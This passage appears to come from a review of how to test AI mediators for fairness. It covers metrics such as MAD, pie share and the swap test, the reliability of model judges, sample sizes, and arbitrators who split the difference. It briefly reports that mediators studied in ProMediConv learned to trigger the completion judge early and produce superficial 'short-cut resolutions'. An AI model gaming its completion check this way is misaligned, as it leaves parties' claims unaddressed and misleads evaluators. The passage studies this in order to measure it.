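Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, also objected to judging a mediator mainly by its success rate. They took 972 Chinese cases from 15 published books on mediation and had language models rebuild them as dialogues while keeping to the recorded facts and applicable law. A model then labels each party at each turn with one of four ordered behaviour states, based on a psychological theory that people change their behaviour in stages.

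Their metric, mean attribute difference (MAD), subtracts each party's first state from its last, averages the differences within a case, and then averages over the cases:

MAD = average over cases of [ average over parties of (final state − initial state) ].

A mediator can settle fewer cases and still score higher on MAD. ProMediAgent, which Wei and colleagues trained on their own data, settled 91% of the test cases within 20 turns and scored 0.99. Qwen2.5-7B, prompted with advice from another model, settled 77% but scored 1.09, the highest of any system.

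Wei and colleagues give a reason why the difference matters. They found mediators reaching "short-cut resolutions", superficial agreements that leave some of a party's claims unaddressed. They attribute this to the model that decides when a mediation is complete, because a mediator can learn to trigger that decision early. In their example, the quicker mediation looks more efficient but scores lower on MAD. This is close to a fairness concern, since an unaddressed claim usually belongs to one side.

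But MAD averages across the parties, so it loses the same information as AgentMediation's satisfaction score. If the tenant moves two states and the landlord doesn't move, the result is 1, the same as if each had moved one state. A party may also move towards reconciliation because the mediator has talked it out of a valid claim. One of the 11 strategies in ProMediConv is strategic ambiguity, and in the example, the mediator tells someone that there is no need to dwell on who is right or wrong. That may be good advice for a young couple, but a tenant with an 80% chance of winning $1,800 could lose money by following it.

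### Measuring what each side gets

Hale and Gratch's experiment measures what each side gets, and it is the only one of these full mediations with human disputants. In it, 164 crowd workers each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played the buyer. The buyer says the wrong jersey arrived and wants a refund, while the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. Some sellers had no mediator, some had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, and some had another crowd worker as mediator.

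The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs. They may also have been better at finding gains for both sides when the parties had different priorities, though this result was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AI mediators would perform against professionals.

Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among four issues to show what they cared about. The buyer's points were fixed at the average from an earlier study. Leaving apologies aside, these were the weights, with the sellers' averages rounded:

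| Issue | Buyer | Average seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund (paid / refused) | 57 | 39 |
| Buyer's review of the seller (kept / removed) | 14 | 30 |
| Seller's review of the buyer (removed / kept) | 16 | 16 |

On each issue, a side scores the issue's weight for that side multiplied by how far it got its way, from 0 to 1. A side's total is the sum of these scores, and the joint gains are the two sides' totals added together. For example, if the seller pays a full refund, the buyer removes the bad review and the seller's own review stays up, the buyer has 57 points and the seller has 46. If the seller's review also comes down, the buyer has 73 and the seller has 30. The joint gains are 103 in both cases, although the second deal moves 16 points from the seller to the buyer. Hale and Gratch paid the human mediators a bonus based on the joint gains, so those mediators had no financial reason to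 prefer either deal.

A researcher can detect the shift by comparing each side's own points with and without an AI mediator. This comparison shows whether sellers do worse with the mediator and whether buyers gain what sellers lose. None of the simulated tests above reports the data needed to make it.

The points can't show whether a deal is fair, though. The scenario leaves open whether the listing was misleading, so nobody can say what the seller owed. The buyer's 57 points and the seller's 46 are on different private scales, so they don't show that the buyer did better. The AI always played the buyer and a person always played the seller, so any advantage could come from the role or from being an AI. A swap test would separate the two, but only if people also played the buyer.

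A dispute scored zero for both sides if either one walked away. The rule is reasonable in a game where nobody gets a bonus without a deal, but it treats the alternative to settling as worth nothing. In the deposit dispute, the tenant's alternative is going to court, which is worth $1,140 on average. Scoring that as $0 would make a $600 settlement look like a gain.

Sellers' priorities were also unstable. When Hale and Gratch asked about them again after the talks, the new answers had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the first. Some sellers may have changed their minds along the way, and a mediator can encourage this. If a mediator persuades a seller that the refund never mattered much, a score based on the original weights still counts a loss that the seller no longer feels.

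The mediators in this experiment could also see both sides' priorities, unlike those in SoCRATES. This information helps a mediator find trades, but it could also help the mediator predict which side will concede.

### How far to trust the judges

In most of these tests, a language model reads a transcript and scores it. To check their model's scores, Chen and colleagues had legal experts rate 50 mediations on each measure and compared DeepSeek-V3's ratings with the majority view of three experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

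| Measure | Model and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.358 | 0.344 |
| Consensus | 0.519 | 0.529 |
| Litigation risk | 0.672 | 0.613 |

Agreement on satisfaction is weak, but the model isn't really the cause, since the experts agreed with each other no better. People apparently can't tell from a transcript how satisfied a party is. A half-point change in satisfaction, like the one with an accommodating party, is therefore poor evidence that nobody lost out.

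A second model is a weaker check than it seems. On consensus, the three models Chen and colleagues compared agreed with each other at 0.82 to 0.91, but with the experts at only 0.52 to 0.54. The models apparently interpret text in similar ways that differ from the experts', so if one mistakes a tenant's politeness for contentment, the others may well do the same.

A judge can also miss what its instructions tell it to look for. AgentMediation's instructions for scoring litigation risk list over-accommodation that suppresses a party's core demands as a sign of medium risk, which scores 50. Yet when every party was accommodating, the average risk score was 16.75, the lowest in the experiment. Either the parties were not suppressing their core demands, or the judge did not detect that they were.

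Liu and colleagues report that ProMediate's consensus scores ranked two passages of conversation in the same order as human annotators 91% of the time. Yun and colleagues tested the same method on a harder task, rating how much agreement there was in each exchange, and its ratings correlated at only 0.37 with those of their annotators. Yun and colleagues' own judge reached 0.82. It scores a topic only at the turns where the parties discuss it, while ProMediate's judge scores every topic at every turn. Yun and colleagues call their annotators experts, but they were two graduate students working under a researcher with training in negotiation, so the 0.82 doesn't measure agreement with experienced mediators.

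ProMediate also has a judge that rates how skilful each intervention was. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether consensus then improved. Liu and colleagues suggest that good mediators sometimes have to bring disagreements into the open before resolving them, and that stubborn parties reject good advice. Both explanations are plausible, but a high skill rating is still no evidence that the mediator helped, let alone that it helped both sides equally.

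Scoring the terms would avoid much of this difficulty, because two people who read a signed agreement for $1,260 will agree on how much the tenant got. A judge is still useful for terms such as a reference letter or a promise to repair, and for spotting mediations where the parties only seem to have agreed.

### The missing test

The tests differ in who plays the disputants, what the mediator sees and whether one party is stronger:

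| Test | Disputants | Mediator sees | One party stronger? | Scores who got what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMediation | Language models | Facts and conversation | Yes, through conflict modes | No |
| ProMediate | Language models | Conversation | No, the group shares one mode | No |
| SoCRATES | Language models | Background, topics and conversation | Only in manner or culture, in some conditions | No |
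| ProMediConv | Language models | Background and conversation | Not varied | No |
| Hale and Gratch | People against GPT-4o | Conversation and both sides' priorities | Not varied | Yes, in points |

None of these tests varies one party's strength while holding the merits fixed and compares the resulting terms with a baseline. No other published test appears to do so either. SoCRATES and ProMediConv, the most recent of the benchmarks, don't mention one in their reviews of earlier work. Liu and colleagues describe the risk that a mediator will favour some participants over others, and call fairness in AI mediation an open challenge.

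AgentMediation comes closest on the first two requirements, because it changes one party's manner while keeping the facts of the dispute the same. It has also produced more than 14,000 mediations, each with a final proposal. For disputes about money, a researcher could use these proposals to compare what the same party receives in the ordinary version and when it is accommodating, without running another mediation. The researcher would still lack a legal baseline, because the experts listed the relevant provisions but not the sum that followed from them. The comparison would also have to separate claimants from respondents, since an accommodating claimant lowers the payment and an accommodating respondent raises it, and the two effects could cancel out.

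SoCRATES would need a little more work. It records each party's priorities and its position on every topic throughout the talks, so a researcher could see whether the composed or the volatile party moved further on the topics it cared about most. But the priorities cover whole topics, so someone would still have to decide what each option within a topic is worth to each party. For example, a regulator that wants $70 million for the emergency department might consider $40 million nearly as good or nearly useless, and the recorded priorities don't show which.

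The jersey experiment could provide evidence from human sellers. Its buyer is a language model, so the researchers could make it forceful with half the sellers and mild with the rest, while keeping its priorities and limits the same. They would also need to specify what the listing said, so that one side was right. Comparing the two groups' scores would then show how many points sellers lose to a forceful buyer with no mediator, with an AI mediator and with a human one.

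## Metrics that show whether forceful parties gain

Suppose a tester runs the deposit dispute with two hypothetical mediators, A and B. In half the runs a forceful landlord faces a mild tenant, and in the other half a forceful tenant faces a mild landlord. Every run ends in agreement, and the tenant receives these amounts on average:

| | Forceful landlord | Forceful tenant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
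| Mediator A | $1,190 | $1,690 | $1,440 |
| Mediator B | $1,400 | $1,480 | $1,440 |

With Mediator A, a tenant does $500 better as the forceful party than as the mild one, compared with only $80 better with Mediator B. Agreement rates and average settlements don't reveal this difference in fairness, because both mediators have the same agreement rate and their settlements average exactly the expected judgment of $1,440.

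A tester can calculate six metrics from payments like these. In the formulas, S is the average payment to the tenant, S_L is that average when the landlord is the forceful party, and S_T is that average when the tenant is.

| Metric | Formula | What it detects | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | S − baseline | A lean towards landlords or tenants | Yes, for bargaining |
| Share of the zone | (S − $1,140) / ($1,740 − $1,140) | Who keeps the savings from settling | Yes, for bargaining |
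| Assertiveness effect (E) | S_T − S_L | Whether the terms follow the forceful party | Not for mediation; a simple subtraction |
| Slope | Change in S per level of assertiveness | How much pressure it takes to gain | For personality traits |
| Gain from exaggerating | Change in S / change in the demand | Whether asking for more pays | In related forms |
| Mediation gap | E with mediator − E without | Whether the mediator adds to the advantage | No; a simple subtraction |

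### Distance from the baseline

With Mediator A, the signed distance from the expected judgment is −$250 when the landlord is forceful and +$250 when the tenant is, so the average is zero.

The average distance is still worth reporting, because a mediator that settles at $1,250 whichever party is forceful would pass the swap test despite an average distance of −$190.

Ignoring the signs of the distances would distinguish the two mediators here, giving $250 for A and $40 for B. But absolute distances from single runs also include random variation. If assertiveness had no effect on a mediator's settlements, and they varied randomly around $1,440 with a standard deviation of $150, the average absolute distance would still be about $120.

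Liang and Xu report a signed distance for bargaining without a mediator, calculated as the buyer's share of the gains minus the share that theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, buyers took 40.2%, which was 27.1 percentage points above the prediction. When the buyer was much more patient, buyers took 70.9%, which was 20.5 points below it. Swapping which side was more patient moved the split by about 31 points, when the theory predicted about 78. The average of the two distances is only 3.3 points because they have opposite signs, which makes the theory look more accurate than it is.

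### Share of the bargaining zone

A $500 shift is most of what the parties are bargaining over in the deposit dispute, but it would hardly matter in a construction dispute with a zone of $50,000. Dividing each shift by the width of its zone makes the two comparable. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, called pie share, to rank language models that bargain in exercises from business-school courses. A party's surplus is what the deal is worth to it minus what its alternative is worth, and its pie share is its surplus divided by the two sides' combined surplus.

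In the deposit dispute, the two surpluses always add up to $600, so the tenant's pie share equals the tenant's share of the zone. Mediator A gives the tenant 8% when the landlord is forceful and 92% when the tenant is. Mediator B gives the tenant 43% and 57% in the same two cases.

If the parties can trade something other than money, the combined surplus can grow, and a smaller share of it may be worth more. For example, the reference letter is worth $200 to the tenant and takes the landlord $20 worth of effort. If the parties settle at $1,280 plus the letter, the tenant gains $340 and the landlord $440. Compared with a $1,440 settlement without the letter, the tenant's share falls from 50% to 44%, but the tenant gains $40 more. The tester should therefore report each side's gain in dollars alongside its share.

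The share also becomes unstable when the zone is narrow. If going to court cost each side only $30, a $50 change in the settlement would move the share by 83 percentage points. The share can also hide the effect of a weaker alternative, because a tenant whose weaker alternative lowers the zone still gets 50% by settling in the middle of it.

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) uses a similar scale that runs from the buyer's target price to the seller's. Targets are riskier for measuring assertiveness because a forceful persona may come with a more ambitious target, which would change the scale.

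### The swap test

The assertiveness effect is the difference between the two halves of the swap test:

E = S_T − S_L

Switching which party is forceful changes the payment by $500 under Mediator A and by $80 under Mediator B. A change of zero would mean that the payment does not depend on which party is forceful.

E combines what the tenant gains by being forceful with what the tenant loses to a forceful landlord. To separate the two, the tester needs runs in which both parties are mild. If these runs settle at $1,440 with Mediator A, each party gains $250 from being forceful. If they settle at $1,640, a forceful landlord gains $450 and a forceful tenant only $50. That is a very different problem, but E is $500 in both cases.

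The closest published data come from bargaining without a mediator. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) reports prices for every pairing of seller and buyer personas. Competitive or cunning sellers got high prices from cooperative or altruistic buyers, and prices tended to drop substantially when the personas switched roles. The difference between the two prices is a swap effect for that pair of personas.

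A test with many disputes also has to account for roles and speaking order. PieArena uses a statistical model in which a party's expected share of the pie depends on the difference in skill between the two sides, plus adjustments for speaking first and for the party's role in that scenario. A tester could replace skill with assertiveness and estimate all three effects at once. This works only if the forceful party speaks first in half the runs. Zhu and colleagues balance the order in this way and have every model play both roles against every other model.

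### Neutrality when the order changes

Speaking order can affect a model's judgment even when nobody is trying to persuade it. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 900 questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The paper defined neutrality as the percentage of questions on which a model took no side. Taking no side meant calling the question debatable or agreeing with both sides when answering directly, and declaring a tie when judging two short arguments.

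Models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers reversed the order of the arguments in half the cases. In a further experiment, two copies of a model debated each question, and a third judged the transcript in both orders. The neutrality score was the average over the two orders.

The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly but took sides much more often when they compared two arguments. A mediator's balanced answer to a general question about deposits is therefore poor evidence that it will treat a landlord's and a tenant's accounts evenly. From reading the transcripts, Radharapu and colleagues also concluded that the judges prioritized the quality of the reasoning and presentation, which could help a party that argues well. The most capable models in the study were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the rates may not apply to current models.

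Averaging over both speaking orders cancels any order effect without showing how large it is. If a mediator gives an extra $100 to whoever speaks first, the average will look even, although every tenant who speaks second loses money. The tester should also report the difference in outcomes between the two orders.

A tie is the right answer only when both sides have equally good support. In the deposit dispute, the tenant has an 80% chance of winning, so a mediator would be wrong to find the two accounts equally convincing. To use this measure on a mediator, the tester can write a forceful and a mild statement with the same evidence, then count how often the mediator prefers the forceful one when it comes first and when it comes second.

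### Several levels of assertiveness

The swap test compares forceful with mild bargaining, but it doesn't show how much pressure a party needs to apply before it gains. To measure that, the tester can define, say, five levels of assertiveness by the landlord's opening offer and the size of each concession, then fit a straight line to the average settlement at each level. The slope is the change in the tenant's payment for each extra level.

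Suppose that mild tenants with Mediator A average $1,440, $1,430, $1,420, $1,410 and $1,190 as the landlord goes from level 1 to level 5. The slope is −$52 per level. A mediator whose tenants lost $52 at each step would have the same slope, but Mediator A's tenants lose only $10 per step through level 4 and then $220 at level 5. The tester should publish the average at every level, because a sudden drop suggests that something specific about the level 5 landlord, such as opening at $0, causes most of the harm.

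*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) reports slopes of this kind for disputes without a mediator, relating personality traits to scores in the same type of buyer-seller dispute that Hale and Gratch used. More agreeable GPT-4 agents scored lower in both roles, with slopes of −2.62 for buyers and −3.32 for sellers. Among people, no trait was significantly associated with the score. A slope measured with simulated parties may therefore exaggerate how much a real person's manner affects their score.

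### The gain from exaggerating

Exaggeration is one of the easiest kinds of pressure to measure because a tester can set a party's demand to the dollar. The metric is the extra payment divided by the extra demand. If a tenant asks for $600 more and receives $150 more, the tenant has gained 25 cents for each extra dollar demanded.

Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, proposed a model that shows how such a gain can arise. They studied arbitrators in wage disputes, who see each side's last offer before deciding. In the model,

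award = w × F + (1 − w) × [d × M + (1 − d) × U]

where F is what the facts alone would justify, M and U are the offers of management and the union, w is the weight on the facts and d divides the remaining weight between the two offers. If w is 1, the arbitrator ignores the offers. If w is 0 and d is ½, the arbitrator splits the difference.

Suppose a mediator proposes settlements this way, with w = d = ½ and F = $1,440. If the landlord offers $1,080 and the tenant asks for $1,800, the midpoint of the offers and the proposal are both $1,440. If the tenant asks for $2,400 instead, the midpoint rises to $1,740 and the proposal to $1,590, although the evidence is the same.

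Farber and Bazerman expected arbitrators to rely more on the facts when the offers are far apart. If the larger demand raised w, the weight on the facts, from 0.5 to 0.8, the proposal would be $1,500, and the tenant would gain only 10 cents per extra dollar. Farber and Bazerman's estimates, from practising arbitrators who each decided 25 hypothetical cases, supported the model. But *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* found in other data that arbitrators tended to split the difference, with virtually no sign that they used the facts.

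In real cases, a party with good evidence asks for more, so someone who studies only the case files may mistake the effect of the evidence for the effect of the demand. Farber and Bazerman used hypothetical cases partly to avoid this problem. A tester can go further and assign the demands at random.

The tester should also try several sizes of exaggeration. *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) cites numerous studies in which larger demands led jurors to award more, whatever the strength of the evidence. But some argue that an extreme demand can backfire, so a mediator might reward a tenant who asks for $2,400 and dismiss one who asks for $6,000.

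Economists use a similar quantity to judge whether a procedure rewards honesty. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), on dividing a limited sum among claimants, shows that overstating a claim is profitable whenever each extra dollar claimed brings in more than it adds in penalties. If a mediator awards 25 cents for each extra dollar demanded and imposes no penalty, a party gains by exaggerating. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) measures the gain from misreporting as "regret" and lets the designer limit it. A tester could likewise set a limit in advance, such as $30, on how much a party may gain by exaggerating its demand.

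### With and without the mediator

If the assertiveness effect is $300 when the same parties bargain without a mediator, Mediator A has increased the forceful party's advantage by $200 and Mediator B has reduced it by $220. A mild tenant facing a forceful landlord might get $1,290 without a mediator, $1,190 with Mediator A and $1,400 with Mediator B.

The tester should look for an assertiveness effect close to zero and use the gap to judge whether the mediator helped. A more negative gap is not always better, because a mediator that penalised forceful parties could have an effect of −$300 and a gap of −$600.

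The gap also depends on how the disputants behave without a mediator. If the simulated landlord gains nothing from being forceful in unmediated talks, any gain in mediated ones will count against the mediator. A more capable disputant model might produce a different gap for the same mediator, so researchers who publish a gap should name the models that played the parties.

### Mediations that end without agreement

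Forceful parties may cause more impasses, which a tester will miss by averaging only the signed settlements. Suppose all 100 mediations with a mild landlord settle, at an average of $1,440. With a forceful landlord, 60 settle at the same average and 40 end in impasse. Judging by the settled cases alone, the landlord's manner seems to make no difference.

To include the other 40, the tester gives each party the value of its own alternative:

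- Tenant's outcome: the settlement, or $1,140 after an impasse.
- Landlord's cost: the settlement, or $1,740 after an impasse.

The tenants' average is now 0.6 × $1,440 + 0.4 × $1,140 = $1,320, which is $120 less than with a mild landlord. The landlords' average cost is 0.6 × $1,440 + 0.4 × $1,740 = $1,560, which is $120 more. The landlords' forcefulness has hurt both sides, who lost the money to court costs. A single settlement figure cannot show this, so in any test with impasses the tester should calculate the assertiveness effect separately for each party.

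The same correction applies to exaggeration. Suppose a tenant who asks for $2,400 settles at $1,590 in 80% of cases, while a tenant who asks for $1,800 settles at $1,440 in 95%. With impasses included, the averages are $1,500 and $1,425. The gain from exaggerating is therefore $75, half the $150 difference between the settlements.

A mediator also changes which cases settle, which makes settlements with and without one hard to compare. If it brings the most stubborn landlords to an agreement, its average settlement may be lower simply because the unmediated average leaves those landlords out.

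When a negotiation ends without a deal, PieArena gives each side the value of its alternative. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, reports one score that counts a failed negotiation as zero gain and another that covers only completed deals. Comparing the two shows whether an agent does well overall or only when it closes a deal. *TERMS-Bench* also counts deals that lose money as losses instead of rounding them up to zero. Likewise, a tenant in the deposit dispute who signs for $600 should have a share of −90%, not 0%.

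The score given to a walk-away matters most when walk-aways are common. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator ended in a walk-away, compared with 54.2% without a mediator and 58.0% with a human one, though chance could easily explain the differences. Each walk-away scored zero, and a different score could have changed every group's average.

Metrics should use the true value of a party's alternative to settling, even when the party is mistaken about it. A tenant who thinks court is worth $600 and walks out still has a claim worth $1,140 on average. Using that average is also better than simulating the court's decision in each run. A simulated judgment leaves the tenant with either $1,500 or a $300 loss, which adds a lot of random variation and no information about the mediator.

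The tester needs to count talks that run out of turns separately from talks that a party abandons. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* makes this distinction. Parties that ran out of turns might have settled with a few more messages, which the tester can check by rerunning a sample of those talks with a higher limit.

### Who has to concede and whose claims disappear

The payments show that Mediator A's tenants lose money to forceful landlords, but not how. The transcripts may help explain this. A tester can count how often the mediator asks each party to concede, then check whether the requests shift towards the mild party after the swap.

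Raw counts of the mediator's requests to each party can mislead when one party is further from the expected judgment. A landlord who has offered nothing is $1,440 from it, while a tenant who asks for $1,800 is $360 away. An even-handed mediator would probably ask more of the landlord, so equal numbers of requests could be a sign that it favours the landlord. Recording each party's distance from the expected judgment at the time of each request helps in interpreting the counts.

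Existing coding schemes need one more label, for which party a suggestion asks to give something up. Hale and Gratch used a language model to classify mediators' messages and found that AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities, compared with 7% for human mediators. But the categories they report describe only the type of suggestion. In one of their transcripts, a human mediator asks the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returns the jersey, which asks something of both sides but considerably more of the seller.

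A mediator's summary can also disadvantage a party by leaving out its claims. The tester lists the distinct claims each party has made and checks which ones appear in the summary. If the summary leaves out two of the tenant's five claims and none of the landlord's five, the omission gap is 40 percentage points. Repeated claims count only once, since a forceful landlord may make the same point six times. The tester should also mark which claims matter to the result, because leaving out the dated photographs could change the settlement by hundreds of dollars, while leaving out a complaint about parking might not change it at all.

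Research on other kinds of summary suggests that the check is worthwhile. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 public opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. This result may not carry over to mediation, where a mild tenant is one of only two parties. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes between including a speaker and representing the speaker's position faithfully. A mediator could do the first but not the second by reporting that the tenant "is upset about the deposit" when the tenant has supplied an inspection report.

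The parties' behaviour can show where the pressure takes effect. Shah and colleagues measure the distance of each opening offer from the middle of the bargaining zone and the fraction of turns in which a party refuses to move. If the tenant's opening demand is the same with both mediators but the tenant concedes faster after Mediator A's messages, those messages are the likely cause. Researchers can also use these measures when talks fail.

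A language model will usually code the transcripts, and some of its labels will be wrong. When Hale and Gratch compared GPT-4.1's emotion labels with people's ratings, the correlation was 0.58 for anger but only 0.03 for fear. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual calculation made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications, because it ignored how much the results varied with the judge model and the wording of its prompt. Coding more transcripts with the same model and prompt doesn't remove that error, but coding a smaller sample with several models and prompts gives a better idea of its size.

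None of these measures can replace the payments as a metric, because a mediator might direct most of its requests to the tenant and still reach $1,440, or divide them evenly and reach $1,190.

### How many disputes and how many runs

Testing a mediator on the deposit dispute alone shows only how it handles that dispute, no matter how many times the tester repeats the test. To support a general claim, the tester needs to run a range of disputes, each in both halves of the swap test, then calculate E for each dispute and average the results.

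*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why this pairing helps. Some disputes are worth more than others, and subtracting within each dispute removes that variation. Suppose average settlements differ between disputes by about $600, and the test uses one set of 40 disputes with forceful landlords and another set of 40 with forceful tenants, running each dispute five times. The 95% margin on the assertiveness effect would be plus or minus about $265, so Mediator B's $80 effect would be too small to detect. Using the same 40 disputes for both conditions reduces the margin to about $43.

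That figure assumes that settlements in a single dispute vary by $150 from run to run, and that the true effect varies by $100 from one dispute to another. With n disputes and K paired runs of each, Miller's approach gives

standard error = √[($100² + 2 × $150² / K) / n]

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that.

| Disputes | Paired runs of each | Total mediations | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | ±$73 |
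| 40 | 5 | 400 | ±$43 |
| 40 | 10 | 800 | ±$37 |
| 80 | 5 | 800 | ±$30 |

The first few repeats of each dispute help a great deal, but after that, additional runs are more useful on new disputes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a model's repeated answers to the same question typically vary more than its results vary with the choice of questions, which is a good reason to run each dispute more than once.

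Miller advises against reducing the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the model's behaviour. The tester would then be measuring a different mediator from the one people will use.

Repeated runs of one dispute are not independent evidence. A tester who treated the 400 pairs in the third row as 400 separate disputes would report a margin of ±$23 instead of ±$37. Miller found that accounting for similar clustering tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Testers can account for it by resampling whole disputes, with all their runs, instead of single runs. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes this method, and *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* used it with 10,000 resamples of its scenarios.

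With the 400-mediation design, Mediator B's effect would be $80 ± $43, or between $37 and $123, which is clearly above zero and below the $300 without a mediator. If a mediator's effect were $20 ± $43, the interval would include zero but also $60, so the test would not show that the mediator ignores pressure. To show that, the tester has to decide beforehand what size of effect is too small to matter, perhaps $50, and the whole interval has to fall within that limit.

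*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance and adds two checks on the test itself. The first compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference. In a mediation test, the tester could run two identical mild landlords under different labels, and the effect should be close to zero. The second check uses cases with a known effect. In a mediation test, the tester could create one by instructing a mediator to favour whoever argues harder. If the metrics don't detect that effect, a result of zero for another mediator is very weak evidence that forceful parties gain nothing.

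Testing many metrics also increases the risk of a false alarm. If no effect exists, the chance that at least one of 12 independent comparisons will look significant at the usual 5% level is 46%. The tester can name one main metric before the runs begin, with the assertiveness effect as the natural choice, and apply a correction such as Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

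### The worst-treated cases

An average effect of $80 could mean an effect of about $80 in every dispute, or an effect of $500 in four disputes out of 40 and about $33 in the other 36. In the second case, the mediator fails badly in a tenth of disputes, and those four may have something in common, such as a tenant with no written evidence. Alongside the average, the tester should report the effect in the worst tenth of disputes and the share of tenants who sign for less than their alternative is worth.

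Miller's formulas are for averages. The worst cases need more care because some disputes will look bad by chance alone. If the true effect were exactly $80 in all 40 disputes, and each were run in five pairs, the estimate for the worst one would still typically be around $285. Rerunning the worst disputes and using only the new results avoids this problem. Fifty new pairs per dispute would measure each effect to within about $59, enough to tell $500 from $80.

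## Why a mediator might favour the more forceful party

Mediator A gives a mild tenant $250 less when the landlord is forceful, but the payments alone don't show why. A forceful landlord may open with a low offer, refuse to raise it, repeat the same claim, argue more fluently and mention thirty years in the business. Any of these could reduce what the tenant receives, and each would need a different fix. To find the cause, the tester changes one at a time and keeps the rest of the dispute the same.

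Nobody appears to have run this experiment on an AI mediator. Most of the evidence comes from human arbitrators and moderators, and from language models used as judges or assistants, so it may not apply to mediation.

| Possible cause | What the tester changes | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference | One party's offer | Human arbitrators |
| Seeking acceptance | The mediator's goal, or how flexible a party seems | Isolated AI mediations, no experiment |
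| Yielding to assertion | How often a party repeats a claim, and when | AI assistants facing one user |
| Persuasion by better argument | How well a party presents the same points | Language models acting as judges |
| Deference to status | A title, or a citation with no content | Human moderators, AI assistants |

To narrow down the cause, the tester gives the transcript to a separate copy of the mediator after the talks and asks for the tenant's chance of winning in court. If the answer is still 80% but the mediator proposed $1,190, the mediator assessed the case correctly but didn't follow that assessment in its proposal. Splitting the difference or seeking acceptance would explain that. If the answer has dropped to 65%, the mediator now puts the expected judgment at only $1,170, and the landlord has changed the mediator's assessment through assertion, argument or status.

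### Splitting the difference

Suppose the tenant asks for $1,800, the landlord offers $1,000 and the mediator proposes the midpoint, $1,400. If the landlord offers $600 instead, the midpoint falls to $1,200. The lower offer saves the landlord $200 and cuts the tenant's gain over going to court from $260 to $60.

Critics of arbitration have long made this complaint. If arbitrators compromise between the parties' final offers, neither side has much reason to concede anything before the hearing. Real cases are a poor test of the complaint, because the offers reflect the facts. Bloom (1987), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, avoided the problem by preparing four cases from the records of police pay disputes in New Jersey and sending different arbitrators the same case with different final offers. These were the results for one town, North Bergen:

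| Employer's offer | Union's demand | Midpoint | Average award | Arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 6 |
| 3.5% | 9% | 6.25% | 5.7% | 5 |
| 0% | 14% | 7% | 7.0% | 3 |

The facts and arguments were the same in every row. When the union asked for 14% instead of 9%, the average award rose by 2.7 percentage points, a little over half of the extra demand.

Across all four cases, the award rose by 0.88 points for each one-point rise in the midpoint, which is statistically indistinguishable from splitting the difference exactly. Yet only 8 of the 55 awards were at the midpoint. Bloom argues that the arbitrators did weigh the facts, but so differently that their views cancelled out in the average. A tester can run the same AI mediator many times on both versions to see whether its own proposals cluster at the midpoint.

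Before publishing their formula for exaggeration, Bazerman and Farber found a weaker effect in *Arbitrator Decision Making* (1983). They had 59 arbitrators each decide 25 invented wage cases in which the offers varied independently of the facts. At the average distance between the offers, the arbitrators put about 65% of the weight on the facts and 35% on the offers. They relied more on the facts when the offers were further apart, so an extreme demand could win less than a more moderate one. For example, if the facts justify a 6% raise and management offers 5%, the researchers' estimates imply that a union would get 6.7% by demanding 10%, 6.9% by demanding 15%, and 6.7% again by demanding 20%.

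Bloom found no sign that arbitrators discount offers that are far apart. He also objected that some of the invented cases made little sense because the offers had no connection to the facts, and that arbitrators awarded one side's offer in about a quarter of decisions. But his own result rests on 55 decisions from 527 mailings. The size of the effect differed between the two experiments, but in both, changing only the offers changed the award.

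Arbitration providers deny that their arbitrators split the difference. In a 2018 study of its own business cases, AAA-ICDR, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, reported that over 94.5% of awards clearly favoured one party and 5.5% fell in the middle. AAA-ICDR has an interest in that conclusion, but the kind of dispute may also matter. A commercial claim often depends on whether someone broke a contract, while no single fact determines the right wage. The deposit dispute is more like the commercial claim, since a court would award $1,800 or nothing. But a mediator has to find a figure in between, so it is freer than a court to split the difference.

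Final-offer arbitration rules out the midpoint by making the arbitrator choose one side's final offer. Farber and Bazerman argue that the arbitrator picks the offer closer to the award that seems appropriate. If that award is $1,440, a landlord who offers $1,000 loses to a tenant who asks for $1,800, because the landlord's offer is $440 away and the tenant's is $360 away. Dropping to $600 would move the landlord further from the award, while raising the offer to $1,100 would win. In theory, though, the two sides' offers still do not converge under this rule, and the evidence on how well it works is mixed. The rule may also favour a landlord with forty flats, who has a better idea of what arbitrators consider appropriate.

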